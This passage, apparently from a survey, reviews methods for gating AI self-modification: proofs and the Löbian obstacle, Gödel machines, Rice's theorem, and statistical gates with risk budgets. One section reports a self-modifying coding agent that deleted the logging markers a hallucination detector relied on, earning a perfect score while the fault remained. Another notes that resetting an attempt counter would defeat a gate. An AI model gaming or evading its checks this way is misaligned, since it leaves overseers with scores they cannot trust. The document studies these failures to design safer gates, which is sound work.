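The agent would have to check all of its successor's actions in advance, which would leave little reason to build the successor. So it must reject a new version that is as trustworthy as itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

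#### Partial ways round

An agent can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T1 be the axioms T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true, let T2 be T1 plus the same principle about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T2 can approve a successor that uses T1, which can approve one that uses T, but the chain stops there.

Such a chain can still be very long. All the levels follow one pattern, so the axioms for even level 10^100 are hardly longer than those for level 2. If T is true of the whole numbers, then every level is true, so the extra levels add no new risk. But each successor has a weaker logic than the agent that built it, whereas self-improvement presumably calls for successors at least as strong as their builder. An agent also couldn't trust an exact copy of itself.

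Fallenstein suggested leaving the number of levels unspecified. Each agent proves that its plan avoids disaster for the next κ steps, where κ is some whole number, and it may rely on its successor's proofs with κ − 1 in place of κ. Every agent in the chain can then use the same axioms. This works best for goals of avoiding something at each step.

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others replaced certainty with probabilities. They proved that a system could in principle hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, to within an arbitrarily small error. But the proof shows only that suitable probabilities exist, not how to compute them.

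Jared Davis designed Milawa, a theorem prover, so that it could replace its own proof checker while avoiding this obstacle. Before installing a faster checker, a user has to prove, with the current one, that every statement the new checker accepts also has a proof that the original checker would accept. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the claim is only about which proofs exist and doesn't require the checker to establish that its own logic is true.

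The checker can be replaced any number of times, and anyone who trusts the original's logic has equal reason to trust the latest version. But no later version can prove anything the original couldn't have proved with enough time, so replacements improve only speed and convenience.

The same method could protect a gate for self-modification. The system could rewrite its gate as long as it proved that the new gate accepts only modifications that the original gate would have accepted if given enough time. A developer could also avoid the obstacle by never letting the system change the gate. In both cases, the developer rather than the system has to believe that the axioms are true, and Löb's theorem doesn't limit what the developer can believe about the system's logic.

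### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which runs an initial problem-solving program while searching for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and a utility function, a formula that scores how well it is doing. The machine searches for a proof that switching to a new program now would give a higher expected score than keeping the current one.

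The current program includes the search for better rewrites. A proof that switching now is worthwhile therefore also shows that waiting for a better rewrite would be worse in expectation. Schmidhuber concluded that the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one, if its axioms are right. The machine can change any part of itself, including the proof search.

This test is far more demanding than a proof of safety. The benefits of even modest improvements depend on facts nobody knows how to write as axioms. For example, a Gödel machine would need axioms about photographs to prove in advance that a lower learning rate would improve the image classifier in the experiment by Wu, Yin and colleagues.

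Löb's theorem also makes it hard for the machine to justify switching to a program that contains a new proof search. Such a program's expected score depends on the rewrites it will later accept. To show that those rewrites will be good, the machine needs some basis for relying on proofs that haven't been found yet, in the same axioms it uses. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, and the recent systems named after it use benchmarks or statistical tests instead of proofs.

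### No method can judge every program

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a limit on checking programs by algorithm. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose someone had a perfect safety checker. For any program X, they could write a new program that first runs X and then does something harmful. The new program is safe exactly if X never stops, so running the checker on it would reveal whether X stops. This would work for every X, which contradicts Turing's result.

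Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends this to self-modification in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Suppose a rule turns each version of a system into the next and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will change its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate of safety only if it stops changing what it computes, so a general AI that keeps improving itself could never have one.

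The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose a routine counts as safe if it always gives an answer and never answers 0. Each modification adds 2 to every answer, except that the new version answers 0 if the old one answers 13 for the same input or any smaller one. The next version of a safe routine is therefore safe only if the current one never answers 13, and no algorithm can determine that for every safe routine.

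If the starting routine returns 2n + 2, all its answers are even and greater than 0. Adding 2 keeps them even and positive, so no version ever returns 13 or 0. This argument proves that every later version is safe, although no two versions compute the same thing.

Rice's theorem applies to methods that must give the right answer about every program. A gate doesn't have to do that, because it can reject any modification that comes without a proof, including many that would have been harmless. The developers of seL4 and CompCert likewise wrote their programs so that they could prove them correct, rather than looking for a method that could judge arbitrary code.

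Gumbau Mezquita accepts part of this reply, noting that the theorem on self-modification no longer applies if developers allow only a suitable set of changes, although this limits the system's ability to improve. Gumbau Mezquita also grants that a particular finite system can be checked in principle, but trying every case may take far too long. Chess, for example, has about 10^44 positions by the paper's estimate, and no computer could examine them all.

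The paper also argues that supervision can't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself have to be a general AI and need its own supervisor. This argument doesn't apply when the system has to supply a proof. Rocq's kernel can check a 600,000-line proof that it could never have found, without being as capable as Claude.

Gumbau Mezquita also constructs, for any schedule of tests fixed in advance, a series of versions that pass every test and are wrong on all other inputs. This is a serious problem for a tester who looks only at outputs and whose choices the system can predict. Gumbau Mezquita extends this argument to every checker that finishes in a finite time, reasoning that such a checker can examine only a limited part of a program's behaviour. But a checker can also read the code. The proof about multiplication by repeated addition is finite, and it would cover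 infinitely many pairs of numbers on a machine with no limit on their size.

### What nobody can specify

A proof needs a formal statement to prove. Developers can formally state many useful requirements, for example that a modification leaves the shutdown routine unchanged, or that the agent never makes a payment without an approval code. Nobody can yet formally state the requirement that most concerned Yudkowsky, that a system's goals remain intact.

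Checking that a successor kept the same goal was easier for the agents in the 2013 draft, because their goal was an explicit formula and a successor kept it by using the same formula. A neural network has no such formula. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can identify which ones contain its goals or state formally what those goals are. Proofs about the code that runs the network don't show what its goals are, because the same code can run a well-meaning network or a malicious one.

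Keles argues that software becomes harder to specify the closer it is to its users. A database has a clear mathematical definition of correct behaviour, but a user interface has only guidelines and preferences. A goal such as acting in people's interests is at least as hard to define as a good user interface. Developers can prove narrower statements about a network, such as a numerical limit on how much its weights can change, but these statements don't describe its goals.

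A modification may also meet the substitute requirement but fail the real one. Suppose an agent keeps its instructions in a file, and its gate accepts only modifications proven to leave that file unchanged. A modification to the part that reads and interprets the instructions could pass this gate and still change what the agent does. Yudkowsky's original post mentioned both the representation and the interpretation of goals, but only the representation has an obvious formal specification.

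### Useful changes that nobody can prove

One commenter in the tiling-agents thread objected to proofs for a different reason. The commenter argued that all optimisation works by generating and testing candidates, and that insisting on proofs limits which candidates the system may keep. A chess program that accepted only what it could prove might establish that there is no checkmate in three moves but miss a checkmate in four that a less constrained program would find. The commenter compared requiring proofs to fighting with both hands tied, which stops people from hitting themselves in the face but does nothing about the larger problem.

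On performance, the record of self-improving systems supports the objection. The coding agent that edited its own agent system greatly improved its benchmark score without proving that any of its changes would help. A Gödel machine with the same model and tools would probably have kept none of those changes.

But Yudkowsky had claimed only that something like proof might suit certain types of modification. A gate can require proof that a change is harmless and use ordinary tests to check whether it is useful. It can also require proofs only for the parts of the system that could ruin everything else, such as the gate itself and the code that controls permissions. In 2013 even this might have taken years of expert work for each new version. After the Signal and Anthropic projects, it looks practical for code whose requirements people can write down.

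The objection is stronger for a network's weights. Retraining can change a system's goals as well as its abilities, and without a formal definition of harm, no one can prove that the retrained system is harmless. A gate that required such a proof would have to reject all retraining, including the harmless kind. If developers exempt the weights from this requirement, they have to rely on testing to check the changes most likely to affect the system's goals.

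## What do today's statistical gates on self-modification guarantee?

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered it impossible in practice to obtain the proofs that Schmidhuber's machine requires. Their system instead evaluates each rewrite by its score on programming benchmarks.

It starts with one coding agent, which has a language model that never changes, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, up from 20% for the first agent.

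This procedure has no error level. Each new agent attempts 10 tasks, then another 50 if it passes, and only the strongest go on to 200. On 60 tasks, chance alone typically moves a score by about six points, so a small difference between two agents is weak evidence that one is better. The system also keeps weaker agents on purpose. The best agent's line of descent included two dips in score, so a gate that accepted only improvements might have prevented that agent from being produced.

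### Keeping whatever scores better

A simpler and more common method is a greedy gate, which replaces the current version whenever a new one scores higher on a test set. In experiments in *PACE* (2026), 33% to 53% of the modifications a greedy gate accepted were false improvements. A gate that ran a statistical test for each decision accepted none of these and still found the one real improvement. In another experiment, the greedy gate accepted about 15 changes per run, and the system's true accuracy drifted below its starting point.

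In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were improvements, depending on the model and task. When a greedy gate reused the same 16 test items throughout, the final version's score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on unseen items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

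However, none of the stricter gates they tested produced better final results than the greedy one, and the decline reported in *PACE* did not recur in their preregistered runs. They also point out that the stated error level of a test like the one in *PACE* applies to one candidate, chosen beforehand and tested on fresh cases. Picking the best of several candidates on the test cases, or reusing those cases in later rounds, invalidates that error level.

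### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues designed the Statistical Gödel Machine to meet these conditions. They published a first version in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. It handles each modification as follows:

1. The system proposes modifications and may compare them on development data as often as it likes.
2. It selects one candidate and freezes it, together with the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
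3. It reserves an error level for this attempt and records the reservation before seeing any results.
4. It draws fresh test cases and runs both versions on each one.
5. If the evidence passes the test, the system installs exactly the version it froze. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
6. It counts the error level as spent, even if the attempt failed or crashed, and continues from whichever version is now installed.

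A false acceptance here means adopting a candidate whose true average score is no higher than the current version's, so it includes useless modifications as well as harmful ones.

### Betting on the new version

For step 5, Wu and colleagues offer several tests. The most flexible one works like a series of bets. Score each test case as X = 1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they do equally well. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each case, bets a fixed fraction λ of the money on the new version. After n cases the gambler has

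E = (1 + λX₁) × (1 + λX₂) × … × (1 + λXₙ).

If the new version is no better than the old one, each X has an expected value of at most 0, so the gambler can't expect to gain on any bet. The gambler's money is then a supermartingale, so its expected value never rises above the original dollar. Statisticians call E an e-value because it can't be negative and its expected value is at most 1 if the claim under test is false. A large e-value is therefore evidence for the claim.

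Ville's inequality quantifies that evidence. If the new version is no better, the probability that the money *ever* reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 1/α dollars. If the probability of getting there were above α, the gambler's expected money at the end would be more than α × 1/α, or one dollar. This is impossible because the gambler starts with one dollar and the game has no expected gain.

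The gate can therefore check the total after every case and accept as soon as it reaches 1/α. With an ordinary 5% test, rechecking after every case would eventually produce a pass by luck.

For an error level of 2.5%, the gambler has to reach 40 dollars. With λ at one half, each win multiplies the money by 1.5 and each loss halves it, so ten straight wins are enough. Reaching 10^100 dollars takes 568 straight wins. If the new version wins only 55% of the cases that separate the two, a gambler who bets half the money each time loses it in the long run. With λ at 0.1, the money grows, but reaching 40 dollars typically takes about 740 such cases. Since nobody knows the best fraction beforehand, the gate can divide the starting dollar among several fractions.

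### Adding up the error levels

The gate has a risk budget δ, usually 5%, which caps the sum of the error levels of all attempts. Let αₖ be the level for attempt k. The proof that the cap works is short:

1. Whatever happened earlier, if candidate k is no improvement, the gate accepts it with probability at most αₖ.
2. The probability of a false acceptance at attempt k is therefore at most αₖ.
3. By the union bound, the probability of any false acceptance, at any attempt, is at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, which is at most δ.

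If the scoring rule and the distribution of cases also stay the same, there is at least a 95% chance that the system's true average score never falls.

One suitable schedule is αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the terms cancel in pairs, and the levels of the first K attempts add up to δ × [1 − 1/(K + 1)]. With δ at 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. The total never exceeds 5% however many attempts there are, so nobody has to set the number in advance.

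The proof doesn't require the attempts to be independent, so each candidate may be built from the last, and all of them may share a flaw. But each test's error rate must stay within its assigned level given everything that came before, which is why the candidate has to be frozen before anyone draws the test cases. The count of attempts also has to persist through restarts. If a system could reset the count before each attempt, it would have up to a 2.5% chance of accepting a useless candidate each time, and after a hundred such candidates it would have up to a 92% chance of having accepted at least one.

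Sengupta (2026) built a version of this gate into a larger agent called SEA, described in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*. An accepted change can alter the situations an agent meets, and Sengupta leaves open whether the total guarantee still holds when that happens. Sengupta left the gate out of SEA's main programming experiments because it took too long to run.

### What the gate gains and costs

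Wu and colleagues tested their gate on a problem small enough to know every true score. A program estimated 36 integrals (areas under curves) by cutting each curve into intervals, and its score was the share of answers within a set tolerance. A modification changed the number of intervals. Each run had 40 proposals, and the researchers simulated 2,000 runs for each gate. All the gates first screened each proposal on eight cases, and the screening-only gate adopted whatever did better on those eight. With a tolerance of 0.001, the results were:

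| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Average final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| A separate 5% test for each candidate | none | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, 5% in total | none | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The Statistical Gödel Machine used about 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone, and its final score was less than two points higher. The separate tests, which have no guarantee for the whole run, did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations. With a tolerance of 0.0001, all three gates reached the same final score of 61%, and even the screening-only gate made no false acceptances. The Statistical Gödel Machine used 3.2 times as many evaluations as screening in that case.

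In a second experiment, the researchers simulated helpful, useless and harmful modifications under four sets of conditions. Testing each modification separately at the 5% significance level produced a false acceptance in 3% to 4% of runs, and the stricter gate reduced this to 0.2% or less. But the stricter gate cost more and produced lower final scores in all four cases. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of useless modifications, which do no damage.

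The stricter gate did worst when improvements were small. When the largest available gain was 0.1, it accepted 0.3 improvements per run, while the separate tests accepted 1.3. It finished with about a quarter of their total gain. The shrinking error levels were partly responsible. At the tenth attempt, the gate would accept a gain of that size 4.6% of the time. No test with the same error level and at most 512 cases could have accepted it more than 14.6% of the time.

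### Limiting the share of bad acceptances

A gate accepts more modifications if it is allowed some mistakes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a gate called TRUST that limits the expected share of accepted modifications that are bad. A modification counts as bad only if it lowers the average score by at least a chosen tolerance.

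TRUST also tests by betting, but each acceptance makes later tests more lenient. If the gate has accepted R modifications, a test at error level α uses α/(R + 1) of the budget. Dividing by R + 1 is justified because another acceptance brings the total to at least R + 1, so a mistaken one adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of accepted modifications that are mistakes. A language model reads each proposal before the test and suggests how much of the budget to use on it. If its suggestions are poor, the gate may miss improvements, but the guarantee still holds.

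The researchers compared several gates on three benchmarks with two language models, in runs of 30 rounds. On average, 45.59% of the modifications that a greedy gate accepted brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The largest drop in a system's score during a run averaged 5 points under the greedy gate and 0.05 under TRUST. The final gains were closer, at about 23.6 points under the greedy gate and 24.8 under TRUST. Of two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine, one accepted no modifications and the other accepted three in 30 runs.

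TRUST's guarantee is far weaker than these results. The researchers set the budget at 30% and the tolerance at ten points, so the theorem guarantees only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted modifications lower the score by ten points or more. The theorem also assumes that reusing the 200 validation examples distorts the results by no more than a chosen allowance, and Gao and colleagues don't know how to determine the right allowance from data. Limiting the share of mistakes may be acceptable for ordinary bugs, but it offers little protection against ruin, which takes only one modification. If a system accepted a billion modifications, the guarantee would allow an average of 300 million that lower the score by at least ten points.

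### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BranchCert, a gate that needs fewer test runs without loosening the guarantee. Suppose a system has eight candidates and 3,000 test tasks. Running the candidates and the current version on every task would take 27,000 runs. BranchCert runs every program on the tasks in the same random order, so each run of the current version is used in all eight comparisons. It stops when it has identified a candidate that meets the requirements or ruled out all eight.

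BranchCert also uses results from earlier rounds to predict new ones, and bets only on the difference between prediction and result. A poor prediction slows the test but doesn't raise its error level, because the gate fixes the predictions before it draws the random order.

The researchers tested BranchCert on recorded rounds in which Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had rewritten its own instructions. BranchCert needed 19.4% of the possible runs on average, while a rule that treated every missing result as the worst case needed 39.9%. BranchCert reached the right verdict in all 384 trials, with error levels that added up to 5% over each series of eight rounds. In live use, it completed twelve rounds on a budget that would have covered only four rounds of complete testing. A gate that used only a few tasks accepted 22 modifications, 18 of which failed the requirements, and the final version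 it produced was slightly less accurate on the main task than the original.

The 5% applies only to the tasks on the list, just as the ImageNet-100 certificate applied only to a fixed pool of images. Even on those tasks, the 5% describes only one set of runs. When Wang and colleagues repeated a round with the model's random word choice switched off, about 6% of the scores still changed.

### The price of 10^-100

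The Statistical Gödel Machine and BranchCert both ran with a total error level of 5%. Reducing it to the 10^-100 of the 2013 debate would cost little. For a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, Wu and colleagues show that a system will detect a true average gain of μ, with at most a probability β of missing it, if the number of paired cases is above

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

For a gain of five percentage points and a 5% chance of missing it, the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)] requires about this many cases:

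| Attempt | Total error level 5% | Total error level 10^-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10,700 | 229,000 |
| 1,000th | 27,200 | 241,000 |
| 1,000,000,000th | 56,400 | 265,000 |

The stricter total multiplies the work by about 21 at the first attempt and by less than five at the billionth, by which point even the 5% schedule has reduced the error level to 5 × 10^-20. At the speed of the ImageNet-100 run, 265,000 cases would take five to six minutes.

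Even the 5% column is hard to meet when testing coding agents. With 200 tasks, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's most thorough tests, this formula guarantees detection only for gains of about 37 points or more. Other tests need fewer cases, but strict guarantees can still block nearly all modifications. In simulations in *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026), a gate with 100 cases for each of six kinds of task required an observed gain of 19 points to accept a modification, and it accepted one across 18,000 runs.

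### What counts as bad

All these gates accept or reject a modification based on average scores, which rare disasters barely change. If a modification raises the average but occasionally causes a disaster, adopting it is correct by the gate's definition, so lowering the error level would not prevent its adoption.

A developer could add a rule that rejects any candidate that causes a disaster during testing, but the zero-failure bound would still limit what the tests can show. At an error level of 5%, 229,000 cases without a disaster show only that disasters happen in fewer than about one in 76,000 uses. At an error level of 10^-100, the same cases show only that the rate is below about one in 1,000.

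Averages can also hide losses that are common enough to measure. Hamm and Zhang let a small language model rewrite one prompt for six kinds of task. Under gates that checked only the average score, the score on at least one kind of task fell more than 20 points below its starting value at some stage in 13 of 30 runs, even though the average had risen. In one run, a single modification raised the average from 39% to 61% while the score on geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Later modifications repaired the loss by the end of each of the 13 runs, so a test of the final version would have missed them all.

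Checking each kind of task against the previous version limits the damage from one modification, but small losses can add up. If each modification may lower a score by up to five points, ten in a row can lower it by 50. Hamm and Zhang therefore compare every candidate with the *original* version. No score can then fall below its starting level by more than the tolerance plus the measurement error, however many modifications the gate accepts. With this check, or a stricter one that compares against the best level reached so far, none of 30 runs lost a category.

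These checks protect only what somebody has thought to measure. They also don't detect the removal of a spare safeguard. If an agent has three protections against the same failure and a modification removes one, no score changes, because the other two still work.

### A test that the system cannot change

A modification can also raise the score by interfering with the test. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its language model from sometimes making up the results of tools it had never run. The agent's software recorded each real use of a tool with special markers, and a detector flagged a result as made up if the model imitated those markers in its own text.

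One agent earned a perfect score after two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the fault remained. The researchers saw this kind of cheating more often when they didn't hide the detector's code from the agents, as they had here.

A statistical gate would have approved this agent, because its measured score really was higher. If the old version failed every case and the new one passed every case, the gambler who bets half the money each time would reach 10^100 dollars after 568 cases. The error level accounts for bad luck in drawing the cases, but not for a broken detector that gives the wrong answer on all of them.

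Wu and colleagues therefore require a protected layer that no modification can rewrite or bypass. It contains the scoring program, the access to fresh test cases, the code for the statistical test and the record of error levels already used. Any change to this layer needs its own justification, so the guarantee covers a system that can modify everything else.

A developer still has to decide where this layer ends. The agent that earned the perfect score edited its own logging code, which the detector relied on. It was free to change that code, and it never touched the detector itself.

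## Must improvement stop if total risk is held down?

A gate that rejects every modification never accepts a harmful one, but its system never improves. A gate with a fixed risk budget and no limit on attempts gets closer to rejecting everything as its error levels shrink. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) describes "alpha-death", the point at which the error levels are so small that nothing passes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that a large class of gates can't avoid this.

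### Two demands that conflict

Scrivens considers gates that measure some features of a proposed modification and accept or reject it on that basis, and calls them classifiers. Such a gate has an error level, the probability that it accepts a harmful modification, and a pass rate, the probability that it accepts a safe one. Over an endless series of proposals, Scrivens makes two demands:

1. The error levels must add up to a finite total, so that the system has some chance of never accepting a harmful modification.
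2. The pass rates must add up to infinity, so that the system never stops accepting safe ones.

These demands conflict because safe and harmful modifications can look alike. Suppose the gate gives each modification a score. The scores of harmful modifications follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of safe ones follow the same curve with mean 1. The distance between the means, here 1, is called the separation. A gate that accepts scores above 1.64 lets through 5% of harmful modifications and 26% of safe ones. Raising the threshold to 4.75 lets through only one harmful modification in a million, but only about one safe one in 11,500.

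Scrivens derives a general link between the two rates:

1. Let L be the number of times more likely a score is for a safe modification than for a harmful one.
2. The pass rate is then the average of L over harmful modifications, counting L as 0 for those the gate rejects.
3. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, gives

pass rate ≤ C × (error level)^β.

Here β is between 0 and 1, and C is larger when safe and harmful modifications are easier to tell apart. For the bell curves above, one valid choice is β = 2/3 and C = 2.72. If the nth test has an error level of 1/n², the error levels add up to about 1.64. The nth pass rate is then at most 2.72/n^(4/3), and these limits add up to less than 10. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten on average, however long it ran.

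Scrivens proves that the pass rates have a finite sum for every power-law schedule, meaning one whose error levels are at most c/n^p with p above 1. Some statistical gates use such a schedule, δ/[k(k + 1)].

### Eighty-seven safe modifications in a million

For a limited number of proposals, Scrivens calculates exactly how well the best possible classifier can do. With bell curves, a separation of Δ and an error level of δ, its pass rate is

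Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. It does best by dividing its budget equally among the proposals. With a million proposals and a budget of one expected false acceptance, each test gets an error level of 10^-6. Φ⁻¹(10^-6) is −4.753, adding a separation of 1 gives −3.753, and 0.0000872 of the curve lies below that. Over a million proposals, this comes to about 87 accepted modifications.

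Scrivens compares this total with 500,000 for a verifier, a gate that accepts only what it can prove safe. The 500,000 holds only if the verifier can prove half of the safe modifications safe. Both totals are calculated as if all million proposals were safe, while the budget of one false acceptance is calculated as if they were all harmful.

That budget is far looser than a 1% total risk over a billion modifications, which requires an error level of 10^-11 for each one. At that level, the formula allows only about six safe modifications in a billion. Scrivens doesn't apply the formula to the 10^-100 of the 2013 debate, but there it gives the gate a pass rate of about 1.1 × 10^-91 for safe modifications. A system that proposed a billion of them would almost certainly never change.

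### What more evidence can do

Scrivens exempts some schedules that decay more slowly than any of these power laws. For example, error levels of 1/(n ln² n), starting at n = 2, have a finite sum. In the bell-curve example, the best classifier's pass rates under this schedule still add up to infinity, so improvement never stops, but it becomes extremely slow. With a budget of one expected false acceptance, the ceiling rises from 87 safe modifications in a million proposals to about 290 in a billion.

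A more important limitation is that the classifier sees a fixed amount of evidence about each modification. A gate can instead run the new version many times. If it averages n independent scores, the random variation shrinks and the separation grows from Δ to Δ√n. With a separation of 1 per observation, the same formula gives:

| Error level per modification | Pass rate with one observation | Observations for a 50% pass rate |
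|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 8.7 × 10^-5 | 23 |
| 10^-11 | 5.8 × 10^-9 | 45 |
| 10^-100 | 1.1 × 10^-91 | 453 |

So 23 observations per proposal would let a classifier match the verifier's 500,000, and about 450 would give a safe modification an even chance of passing at 10^-100. A gate can also meet both of Scrivens's demands forever if it collects slightly more evidence at each attempt, and the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Scrivens extends the theorem to modifications that change in nature over time, but only if there is a fixed limit on how different the safe and harmful ones look. Collecting more evidence at each attempt removes that limit, so the extended theorem does not apply to such a gate.

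All this depends on harm showing up in the observations. If a modification fails only once in 10^11 uses, the zero-failure bound still applies, and 450 observations will almost certainly miss the failures. If the tests leave out the situations in which the modification does harm, the separation is zero.

The classifiers in Scrivens's experiments had little evidence. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) describes 18 of them, which judged changes to a 240-weight neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. In the main comparison, they received the weights, summary statistics of the weights, or both, but no data on how the robot moved. One deep network classified all 1,000 of its training examples correctly, but on new changes its error levels added up to 52 and its pass rates to only 66. On three other simulated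 robots, the measured separation was between 0.06 and 0.09.

Scrivens also tried three gates that ran the robot in simulation. With only partial simulations, all three accepted harmful changes. With full access to the procedure that defined safety, two of them accepted no harmful changes and still accepted some safe ones. The obstacle for those two was the resources needed to gather the evidence.

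#### A limit without the exemption

Wu and colleagues, who designed the Statistical Gödel Machine, proved a related result that also covers slowly decaying schedules. Suppose no test result is more than C times as likely for the candidate as for a useless one. A test with error level α then accepts the candidate with probability at most Cα. Over an endless series of attempts, the expected number of acceptances is therefore at most C times the risk budget. No such C exists for Scrivens's bell curves, because a high enough score can be arbitrarily strong evidence of safety.

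If each attempt uses N yes-or-no observations, C is at most 2^N. With ten observations and a total risk budget of 5%, the expected number of acceptances over a gate's whole life is at most about 51. With the 512 observations that Wu and colleagues allowed in their simulations, the limit is about 7 × 10^152, too high to matter in practice. But with a budget of 10^-100 and 300 observations per attempt, the limit is about 2 × 10^-10. It doesn't exceed one until each attempt uses 333 observations, the same number as the coin tosses needed for a 10^-100 error level.

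Wu and colleagues state that this doesn't force every system with a limited lifetime risk to stop improving, because a gate may be able to collect more evidence as it goes. But collecting that evidence takes resources. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far a self-improving agent can get, and that its progress may stall in practice.

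### A ball of safe changes

Scrivens's alternative to a classifier is to prove that every sufficiently small change to the weights is safe. The proof for the simulated robot runs as follows:

1. With its present weights, the robot stays at least a distance m from every obstacle on a fixed list of routes.
2. Changing the weights by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d. The number L is called a Lipschitz constant.
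3. If d is less than m/L, the path moves by less than m, so the robot still misses every obstacle.

The gate therefore accepts any weights within a ball of radius m/L around the current weights. In one experiment, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the radius was about 0.0073. Checking a change took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a simulation.

This gate also accepts or rejects a modification by measuring a feature, its distance from the present weights. The theorem does not apply to this gate because it assumes that harmful modifications can have any feature value that safe ones have, whereas a proof shows that no harmful modification lies inside the ball. As with Freivalds' check of a matrix product, the very low error level comes from a proof about where errors can be.

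The ball is small, though. When Scrivens gave the verifier changes as large as those given to the classifiers, it accepted none. It accepted all 500 proposals once the changes were about 30 times smaller. The comparison between 87 and 500,000 therefore does not account for how much each accepted modification can achieve.

#### Is the constant right?

The guarantee fails if the true Lipschitz constant is larger than the value used in the gate. Scrivens calculated provable constants for networks of up to 17,408 weights. For the largest network, the provable value was 6,533, while the estimate from random sampling was 8.5. Using the provable value makes the ball more than 700 times narrower than using the estimate. But relying on samples brings back the problem of rare cases, because the samples may miss the direction in which the system is most sensitive. In a harder robot task, Scrivens estimated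 the constant from samples and multiplied it by 2.5 as a safety margin, and one of five runs still produced six false acceptances in 400 checks.

Provable constants can be uselessly large for language models. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a model with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10, which reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model required letting the provable bound rise to 10^264. This constant measures sensitivity to the model's inputs, whereas Scrivens needs sensitivity to its weights, but both calculations must combine worst cases across many layers. Scrivens's formula for language models leaves room for only 2 to 12 training steps inside the ball, depending on the model.

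Scrivens therefore used an estimated constant in an experiment on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The changes affected 147,456 weights added to the model. A changed model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value of 16.3. A model that gave dangerous advice could pass this test if it still predicted ordinary text reasonably well.

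All 50 changes sampled inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of the 100 sampled outside it. Scrivens reports that the verifier accepted 35.2% of safe changes (50 of 142). That percentage depends on how many points the experimenter sampled in each region. With 100 points inside and 50 outside, it would have been about 68%. At an error level of 5%, the 50 safe samples show only that fewer than about 6% of changes inside the ball are unsafe.

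The estimated constant L was 0.168, so the rule m/L would have given a radius of about 97. Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the overall size of the added weights. If the eight unsafe samples lay within 97 of the centre, as seems likely, the estimate of L was too small and the cap kept them outside the radius.

#### Moving the ball

A system that stays inside one ball soon runs out of room to improve. Scrivens lets it move to the best weights found there, checks those weights in full, and draws a new ball around them. This allows unlimited improvement only if the new weights keep passing the full checks and leave a useful margin. In the harder robot task, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten balls in a representative run, and the robot's score stopped improving after the sixth ball.

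Every new ball also depends on the full check being correct. Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. With ten hostile prompts as the full check, the model passed all 42 checks and was safe by that standard at the end of the run. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of the 49 checks, and the final version was unsafe by the stricter standard.

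### What the system can become

Improvement may also become unreliable because a system gains too many ways to fit its data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied when a self-modifying learner is still guaranteed to get close to the best model available to it, given enough i.i.d. examples, whatever their distribution.

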